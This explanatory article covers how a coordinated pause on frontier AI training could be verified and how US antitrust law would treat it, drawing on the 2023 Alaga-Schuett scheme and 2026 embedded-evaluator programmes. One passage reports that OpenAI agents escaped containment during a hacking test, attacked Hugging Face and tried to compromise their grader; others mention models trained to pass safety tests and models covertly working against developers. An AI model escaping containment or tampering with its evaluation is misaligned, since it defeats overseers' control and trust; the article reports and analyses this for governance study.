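# Verifying a coordinated pause on frontier AI training, and its treatment under antitrust law

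## What a coordinated pause is and why rivals want proof

A coordinated pause is an agreement among competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to stop specified training or development work for a time. The parties would be frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, used the term for a scheme in which developers stop after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. By the end of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers had publicly backed slower development in some form, though most had not backed a full stop.

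Each company in a coordinated pause would want verification, which here means evidence that lets it judge whether the others are keeping the agreement. Each would also want to know whether the agreement was lawful, because competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) treats many agreements among competitors to hold back their products as cartels.

### Training, inference and compute

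An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets them. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and software adjusts the parameters according to how well each attempt scored. A training run includes both stages. Inference is running a finished model to produce answers. Developers can use the same chips for training and inference, so a busy data centre might be doing either. This causes much of the difficulty in checking a pause.

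Compute is the computing power that all this consumes. People count it in chips or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a company's stock into H100-equivalents, one of which is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No large cluster reaches that peak for long, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The fraction of the peak that a cluster achieves is its utilisation. The length of a run then follows:

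training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 145 days. The cluster performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP each second, so the run needs 1.25 × 10^7 seconds. The figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a 2025 estimate for a frontier run, and the largest runs at the end of 2026 may well exceed it.

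The number of chips matters most to anyone checking a pause. With 10,000 H100s the same run would take almost four years, and with a million it would take about two weeks. A developer that wanted to cheat in time to profit from it would therefore need a large group of chips, which an inspector could at least in principle look for. Chips and data centres that a company has disclosed to the verifier are called declared compute, and undisclosed ones are called hidden compute. However, a verifier who uses the 16-bit speed in the formula could underestimate what a cluster has done, because an H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with fewer FLOP, so a limit written in FLOP permits more capable models each year.

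### Why stopping alone achieves little

The idea of a pause reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, but they did not propose a way to verify it. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading developer announced a pause in response. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI a few months later.

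One reason for the inaction was that few in the industry then thought the danger was near. But even a company that did think so had little reason to stop alone. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory. Suppose that each of two companies would most like to continue while the other stops, next to stop together, then to race, and least of all to stop alone. Each then does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would have preferred a joint stop.

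How much a company loses by stopping alone depends on its lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The run in the example above lasts nearly five months, so a leader that skipped one like it could easily fall behind, and another company would build a model of about the same capability slightly later.

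The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model. A company that sincerely fears losing control of its own systems might prefer a joint stop even to winning the race. Its only worry is then that it will stop while the others continue, so good evidence that they have stopped is almost all it needs. If companies are still tempted to cheat, evidence of cheating must arrive soon enough for the honest companies to resume training before the cheat has gained much. A check that exposes a secret training run after six months might therefore satisfy companies that prefer a joint stop, but be nearly useless when the temptation to cheat remains.

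### The proposals of 2026

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark from Anthropic's in-house institute, the Anthropic Institute, set out conditions for a pause. Its subject was recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark did not think AI had reached that point, but they reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. On a fixed task of making a small model train faster, Claude had gone from about a threefold speedup to about a 52-fold one in a year. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and Favaro and Clark noted that people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. If machines took over that last part of the work too, they argued, available compute would set the pace of progress,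 and people might have little time to notice that a system had gone wrong.

They wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They said this would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes, because companies will disagree on all three. Without an agreed trigger, each company can say that the dangerous moment has not come. If no end condition is set, a company that is behind can keep asking for more time, and if nobody has the authority to settle disputes, an accusation of cheating gives everyone a reason to leave.

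Favaro and Clark were not optimistic about verification. Even detecting a breach, which they treated as a lower standard than verifying compliance, is harder for AI than for most weapons because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and their inputs have many ordinary uses. They called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous". They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as some precedent from arms control, but such regimes took decades to build. They conceded that one laboratory could pause immediately, but said this would mainly change who the front-runner is.

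Anthropic's own commitment was conditional on the other developers at or near the frontier: it expected to slow down or pause if they verifiably did the same. In June, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the plan as an extremely complex process of AI arms control. Both points seem right. The promise requires nothing of Anthropic until someone builds the means of verification. But a company that believes a lone pause achieves little could hardly offer more than a conditional promise, so the question is whether Anthropic helps to meet the condition.

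The next proposal came from staff of several frontier companies, who published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*; Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the count as 1,324. Signatories included Amodei and Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

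The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that their letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, who endorsed the request and wanted to go somewhat further, reads it the same way in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The narrowness of the request probably helps explain the signatures, because people who disagree about whether it is time to slow down can still agree that nobody could currently carry out a slowdown.

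Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the industry should deliberately slow improvements in capability when safeguards cannot keep up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* described how his view had changed since 2023. At the time of the Future of Life Institute's letter, he thought a slowdown made little sense because models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, and there was little to learn from studying them. By 2026, he wrote, the situation was "totally different". He argued that another year or two before AI reached what he called critical levels could substantially reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment, the work of making systems behave as their developers intend.

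Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* summarised the three steps of his plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards, and global agreements would come last. The plan also included strict limits on AI chip exports. The steps are ordered by how much trust they need. A company can admit evaluators on its own, and what they see could later give rivals a reason to believe its claims. The second step requires competitors to act together, so it is the first to raise a serious antitrust question.

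Within hours, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, which would show each company its rivals' unreleased products. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed towards the "right path forward". He linked it to his own July proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not join them. His absence matters more than it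 would in most industry initiatives, because a single well-funded company that keeps going can remove the others' reason to wait.

As Business Standard reported them, the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis contained no date, no limit in FLOP and no definition of what a company would stop doing. These statements of principle are evidence that the leading companies see the same problem, but they give a rival very little to check.

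### Halting and pacing

Much of the public argument conflates requests for a halt with requests for pacing. In a halt, developers stop a defined activity until some condition is met. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more exactly as moderating when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a specified level of capability. The group has also laid out an ambitious international plan, but it suggests that domestic rules might come first, partly because slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers.

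The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a temporary stop above a threshold, and its 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. Favaro and Clark wanted either a slowdown or a temporary pause to be possible. The company leaders mostly want to control the pace of development. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wrote in the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, that stopping or temporarily pausing AI development would be hard to achieve and also undesirable, though he thought it was time to slow to a speed at which developers could proceed safely. Altman took a similar position that day. He wanted limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people, but he also held it "imperative to continue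 building smarter AI", as quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

Pausing and pacing overlap somewhat. Amodei's legislative proposals would let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a particular model that posed an unacceptable risk, which would be a halt for one company within a system of pacing for the rest. Some critics think pacing concedes too much from the start. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei assumes careful operation can bring the risks down to an acceptable level, and that Anthropic, by racing to set a good example, encourages others to race too.

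Verifying a halt is a different task from verifying pacing. A halt on training runs above a given size is comparatively simple to state: any such run is a breach, and the evidence lies in chips, electricity and time. Pacing requires measuring a rate. Amodei's November proposal, for example, would legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. An inspector would have to know when training ended and what the company's staff and software then did with the finished model. Counting chips would not reveal this, because the forbidden activity is a kind of inference. Anthropic's version also exempts safety and security research, but the same experiment can often serve both safety and capability.

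### Where the talks stand in December 2026

Talks among the companies have so far produced statements and unilateral measures, but no published agreement to pause. In September, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that leading developers had privately discussed creating a new safety body. On 30 November, within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, published their own. They want laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also asked for common industry standards, so that a company that takes longer over testing does not lose out to faster competitors (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic,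 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, and the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning regulation that mainly serves the firms it covers.

Amodei now puts more weight on legislation than on agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported his argument that only a legal requirement would secure wide compliance. The Business Times judged that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections had made a safety law more likely. Amodei also backed three bills on exports of advanced technology, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Lawmakers were negotiating over including the bills in a defence bill due by the end of the year. Chip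 tracking would mainly serve export control, but better records of where chips go would also make it harder to hide compute.

Companies have slowed some of their own work, but rivals would want more than an announcement. Anthropic, for example, decided to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The blogger at Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that nobody outside will see the day training starts. He accepted that something had probably moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the prospectus better evidence than a blog post, but it still comes from the company itself. Smaller-scale research also continued throughout, so even a competitor who believes the disclosure cannot tell how much progress Anthropic gave up.

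Governments are further from a pause than the companies are. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. At a summit in late September, he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, a week before the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant for exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*,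 2026).

Even the warning channel was unfinished. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The Straits Times expected another Trump–Xi meeting in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An incident channel could build some of the trust a pause requires, but it would not show either country whether the other was training a model. Favaro and Clark's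 condition, that several countries stop together, is a long way off.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

An agreement among laboratories to pause, unlike a waiting period imposed by Congress, would be a bargain between competitors and therefore subject to American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Because it covers only agreements, a company that stops training on its own judgment does not violate it, even if rivals then stop for reasons of their own. A plaintiff has to show a common understanding, which need not be written down and can be proved by circumstantial evidence. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and a bare allegation of conspiracy are not enough even to begin a case. It is therefore open to argument whether executives who endorse a slowdown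 in public on the same day have agreed to one, and a class action over the September statements is already under way. Companies that meet Favaro and Clark's conditions would find it much harder to deny an agreement, because they would have settled on a trigger, an end condition and an adjudicator, and would be inspecting one another's compliance.

Once there is an agreement, the outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. Price-fixing is the usual example, but the rule also normally covers bare output restrictions, which are agreements among competitors to produce, develop or sell less. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff shows the harm, the defendants offer a justification, and the plaintiff can reply that a less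 restrictive arrangement would have worked as well. A pause resembles an output restriction, since its direct effect is fewer or later models. The companies would answer that courts reserve the per se rule for kinds of agreement they know well, and that no court has yet judged a joint stop on AI training. They have good reason to want the question settled beforehand, because private plaintiffs who win recover three times their damages, and each member of an unlawful agreement can be liable for the harm that all of them caused. Whether the companies need an antitrust waiver, which is government permission for conduct that the law might otherwise forbid, is disputed.

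## The 2023 scheme for pausing when a model fails a safety test

Favaro and Clark listed the terms that a pause would need but did not draft them. Alaga and Schuett had drafted some three years earlier at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's letter, their scheme called for a pause only when a developer built a model that failed a safety test.

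### The five steps

The scheme begins with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, find security holes in software, help someone make a biological weapon or manipulate people. If a frontier model fails, the second step is for its developer to stop training that model and similar ones. The developer also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and stops publishing related research. A developer cannot restrict access to a model once anyone can download the weights, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participants not to release frontier models openly. They were less sure whether developers should also stop the related research itself.

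In the third step, the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. They could hear of it from the developer whose model failed, from a public announcement or from a third party such as an auditor. The developer of the failed model then contains it, for example by cutting it off from the internet. It also works out why the model failed, tries to make it safer and puts controls around it. In the last step, work resumes once the developers reach a safety threshold.

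Alaga and Schuett did not set a threshold for stopping or for resuming. Pauses are costly and should be rare, so the threshold for triggering one has to be high, but not so high that dangerous models get through. They suggested a stricter standard for resuming, with harder and more varied tests. This seems sensible, because otherwise a developer could adjust the model until it just passed the test it had failed. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a 2026 guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a similar rule as one form that Amodei's plan for coordination could take. Under this rule, a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would need specified alignment certificates before its developer could continue. Somebody would still have to choose the success rate, and there is no generally accepted way to certify alignment.

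### One failed test under the four versions

Suppose company A tests a new model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Companies B and C are halfway through training runs of similar size. Each has spent perhaps ten weeks and a great deal of money, and each would gain by finishing while the others paused. B will want to know whether A's model failed the safety test, whether its own model is similar enough for the pause to apply, and whether C has stopped.

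With voluntary pausing, no company has promised anything. Outsiders expect A to publish a summary of its test results before releasing the model, and they then press B and C to stop. B sees only what A and C choose to publish. If C carries on in secret, a whistleblower will probably have to reveal it, and C's only punishment is bad publicity. A might also run its tests in a way that keeps the model below the threshold, and B and C would then never hear of the problem. Alaga and Schuett considered voluntary pausing the easiest version to bring about, but liked it least.

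In a pausing agreement, A, B and C sign a contract. They hire a third party to run the tests, and A must tell B and C about the failure. The companies monitor one another, decide together when to resume, and take disputes to an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts. B would therefore see some evidence from C, though Alaga and Schuett do not specify how much. Developers might resist showing much to rivals. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which having one laboratory scrutinize another was among the least popular proposals, although more respondents agreed with it than disagreed.

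If C breaks the agreement, it owes a contractual penalty. In many countries a court would not, or could not easily, force C to stop, so C could pay and continue training. Alaga and Schuett propose large penalties tied to revenue, but even those might not deter a company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead.

With a mutual auditor, each of the three companies signs a separate contract with the same auditor and none with the other companies. The contract lets the auditor test all of the company's frontier models and tell the others if one fails. Each company also promises to pause when the auditor reports that another company's model has failed. In the example, the auditor notifies B and C, checks that they have paused, and later decides when they may resume. B does not see C's records, which protects trade secrets but means that B has to trust the auditor. Sharing an auditor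 also means that all three companies face the same tests and thresholds. Alaga and Schuett thought that an auditor with access to the models could monitor compliance to some extent, but might easily miss a model that C had never disclosed. The contract could again impose a penalty, but C would owe it to the auditor. They found this version particularly promising because it seemed useful and achievable.

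Under required pausing, a law obliges A to have an outside auditor test its models, to stop after a failure and to tell a regulator immediately. The regulator alerts B and C, can investigate all three and can fine a company that breaks the rules. It also decides, on the auditor's advice, when work may resume. B would rely on the regulator to find out whether C had stopped. Alaga and Schuett thought the law should eventually require such pauses, but they expected legislation to be slow and worried that companies would lobby to weaken it. A regulator might also have political reasons not to enforce the law.

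### How exposed each version is to antitrust law

Alaga and Schuett said that they were not antitrust experts and asked legal scholars to examine the scheme. Felstead (2025) did so in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and saw little antitrust danger in voluntary pausing, because if B and C read A's results, become alarmed and stop, each has acted alone.

OpenAI's charter shows how a company can go from acting alone to making an agreement. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most intellectual work) before OpenAI does. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argued that stopping could be OpenAI's own decision. But assistance would presumably need the other company's consent, and the two would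 then have an agreement. Public statements also carry some risk. According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*, the subscribers who sued four developers in September accept that one company may slow down by itself, but they treat the companies' public calls for a slowdown as an agreement.

The pausing agreement is the most exposed to antitrust liability. A, B and C would promise one another to curtail research, development and supply, which a court could treat as a bare output restriction and condemn under the per se rule. Required pausing is the safest, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 draft, however, describes the regulator as "asking" the other developers to suspend similar work, and B and C would have a weaker defence if they stopped at a regulator's request than if the statute compelled them to.

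Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, judged the mutual auditor "more defensible" than the pausing agreement, but pointed out that A's failure would still hold back the output of B and C. In his longer paper, he thought an independent auditor and objective tests might support an argument for the rule of reason. He compared the arrangement with industries in which competitors must coordinate for the product to exist. The Supreme Court's example was college sport, where teams have to agree on the rules before they can play.

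This comparison looks rather weak, because two teams need common rules to hold a match, but B can finish its model without any agreement with A. Felstead also wanted evaluations that leave the auditor no discretion, whereas Alaga and Schuett expected that whoever approves a restart would need discretion.

Felstead's central point is that a pause needs commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating to work, and that these features also help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A plaintiff challenging the voluntary pause could point only to three companies stopping at about the same time, and perhaps to some blog posts. Someone challenging the pausing agreement could produce the signed contract, A's notice to its rivals, the inspection records and the penalty clause.

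Vague terms would not necessarily be legally safer. Many lawful joint ventures have detailed contracts, inspections and penalties, and the law forbids only agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Under the per se rule, proving the agreement exists proves most of the case, so the conflict Felstead describes is severe. Under the rule of reason, the same documents might help the companies by showing that the pause covered only certain models, depended on a test and had a defined end. The companies would still have to show a benefit the court would accept, and Felstead doubts that safety would qualify.

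### Whether separate contracts solve the problem

Alaga and Schuett suggested that individual contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they offered no legal opinion. When competitors coordinate through a common partner, American courts call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The Supreme Court found one in 1939 in a case about a Texas cinema chain, Interstate Circuit, which had sent the same letter to eight film distributors. The letter demanded, among other things, that they require minimum ticket prices at later showings of their films. Each distributor could see that the others had received it. The Court did not need proof that the distributors had talked to one another, because each knew that the plan called for joint action and took part.

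A recent decision by Judge Bea (2025), *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, is more helpful to the companies. Competing hotels had independently bought licences for the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court which covers California, held that this choice, followed by higher prices, was not enough for a claim under Section 1. By the same reasoning, AI companies that merely hired the same evaluator would have a good defence. But B has also promised to stop when A's model fails. It knows that A and C have made matching promises, and it would hardly have signed otherwise, so its position is closer to that of the film distributors.

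Federal enforcers have also argued for a broader reading of the law than the court adopted. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) explains their position that competitors can break the law by accepting an invitation to act together, and that hiring a common software provider can count as acceptance. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) summarises a statement the Justice Department filed in February 2026 in a lawsuit over frozen potato products. The department took no position on who should win, but argued that competitors who share information expecting some in return may be acting in concert even if a third party handles the exchange. The auditor's notice to B and C could fit that description, since each company lets the auditor report its failures on the understanding that it will hear about the others'.

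State attorneys general can sue even when the federal government does not, and they are unlikely to give the separate paperwork much weight. The legal alert *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports their view that a venture's form should not determine how closely a court examines it. They also oppose exceptions for particular industries.

Separate contracts probably reduce the legal risk, but partly by making the promises harder to enforce. If C keeps training, A and B suffer, while the auditor loses little. American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far above the loss that a breach was likely to cause, so they might not enforce a large payment to the auditor. The contracts could give A and B the right to sue C, but that would make the commitment among competitors explicit again.

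The companies could reduce the risk further by making their promises independent of one another. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make commitments without discussing them, and avoid mentioning plans to pause when they report a dangerous capability. B might announce on its own that it will stop similar work whenever a credible evaluator finds a specified capability in anyone's model. Because this rule depends on the danger rather than on what C does, B could more easily defend it as its own decision, but B would have no assurance that C would stop too. Anthropic's June promise reads more like an invitation because it depends on what its rivals do.

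The wording of a joint plan also matters. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would probably treat the research plan more favorably, but that plan would let both B and C finish their training runs.

### Unreliable tests and disputes over similar work

Alaga and Schuett were cautiously optimistic that developers could overcome the practical obstacles, but acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. The tests were the most obvious obstacle, because in 2023 they knew of ready-to-use evaluations only for power-seeking, meaning a model's attempts to gain influence that its developers did not intend. A developer could also train a model to pass the tests without making it any safer. In response, they suggested keeping test questions private,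 concealing parts of the method and using long tests in which people take part.

Keeping a test's method secret from developers makes cheating harder, but it conflicts with Alaga and Schuett's answer to another objection, that a company could trigger a pause dishonestly. A leading company might do this to hold back its rivals, and one that had fallen behind might do it to catch up. Alaga and Schuett wanted transparent evaluations, backed by protection for whistleblowers, so that other researchers could see that a test served safety. B cannot examine A's test closely if the method is hidden from developers. An auditor that all three trusted could keep the details secret and vouch for the result, which is a point in favour of the mutual auditor.

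Testing can itself be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett compared some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from their containment environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight. OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning and slowed other development, much as the second step of the scheme would require. But a trigger that depends only on test scores could miss such an incident, because the agents were trying to tamper with the scoring. OpenAI and its rivals also had no agreed rule for whether the rivals should stop similar work.

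The 2023 scheme would not have settled that question either, because it set no cut-off for how similar two models must be. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as ways to judge similarity, but leave the problem for later research. B could say that its model has a different design, and C that it is training mainly on biology. To decide between them, an arbitrator or auditor would have to examine unfinished models, which are among the companies' most valuable secrets. The companies could instead stop every run above a fixed number of FLOP. This would be easier to check, but would also stop work unrelated to the failure.

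Safety research poses a similar difficulty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, can make the model both safer and more useful. Alaga and Schuett would allow such work during a pause but limit the data and compute it used and the capability gains it produced. They also warned that developers might use the pause to improve their methods on small models, then make a sudden leap when large runs resumed. They therefore proposed restricting capabilities research as well as releases. That is reasonable, but small experiments need few chips, so B would find it much harder to tell whether C was complying.

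Even after a model passes, the developer might release a different one. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, outside evaluators tested a version that was not identical to the one OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett proposed comparing the tested and released models' answers to secret questions, or comparing their hashes, short digital fingerprints computed from a model's weights. A matching hash is strong evidence that the weights are the same. But developers often update models after release, and any change to the weights produces a new hash, so the auditor would have to keep testing for as long as the model was in use.

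## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme would need to see much of a company's internal work. By the end of 2026 two frontier developers had begun to let outsiders in, though not mainly to check a pause. In his September essay, Amodei gave embedded evaluators three jobs: to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. In the same passage, quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), he called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, however, an AI company can send its evaluators away, because it lets them in voluntarily.

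### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October, with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. It encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment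 risks.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than outsiders had reason to expect. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

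The redactions could prevent rivals from checking a pause for themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish for commercial reasons. An evaluator would need that information to confirm that a training run had stopped. METR might therefore be able to confirm a pause but publish only its conclusion, which would help rivals only if they trusted METR.

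Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. The consultancy Accenture is also an evaluator, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the upper two can publish without approval.

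SE Gyges, writing a month before Anthropic announced the terms, argued that METR could not be a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would often have to decline the audit. SE Gyges also thought that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. The October terms address part of this, because a right to publish makes it embarrassing to drop an evaluator that has found a problem, but they do not give METR any authority of its own.

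Money looks like a smaller problem. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI has paid outside assessors with funding or subsidised compute and has not tied payment to favourable results. That account predates OpenAI's embedded programme, so current assessors may have different terms.

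### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their assignments are narrower than Altman's September promise of employee-like access would suggest. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, went through the terms:

| Assessor | Assignment | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | Chooses its own priorities, but within that one run |
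| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

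None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first item on Amodei's list. thezvi was glad the assessments were happening and thought OpenAI had chosen good people, but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring systems, but have not yet settled its scope.

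The rules on talking to staff would be a serious obstacle to checking a pause. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

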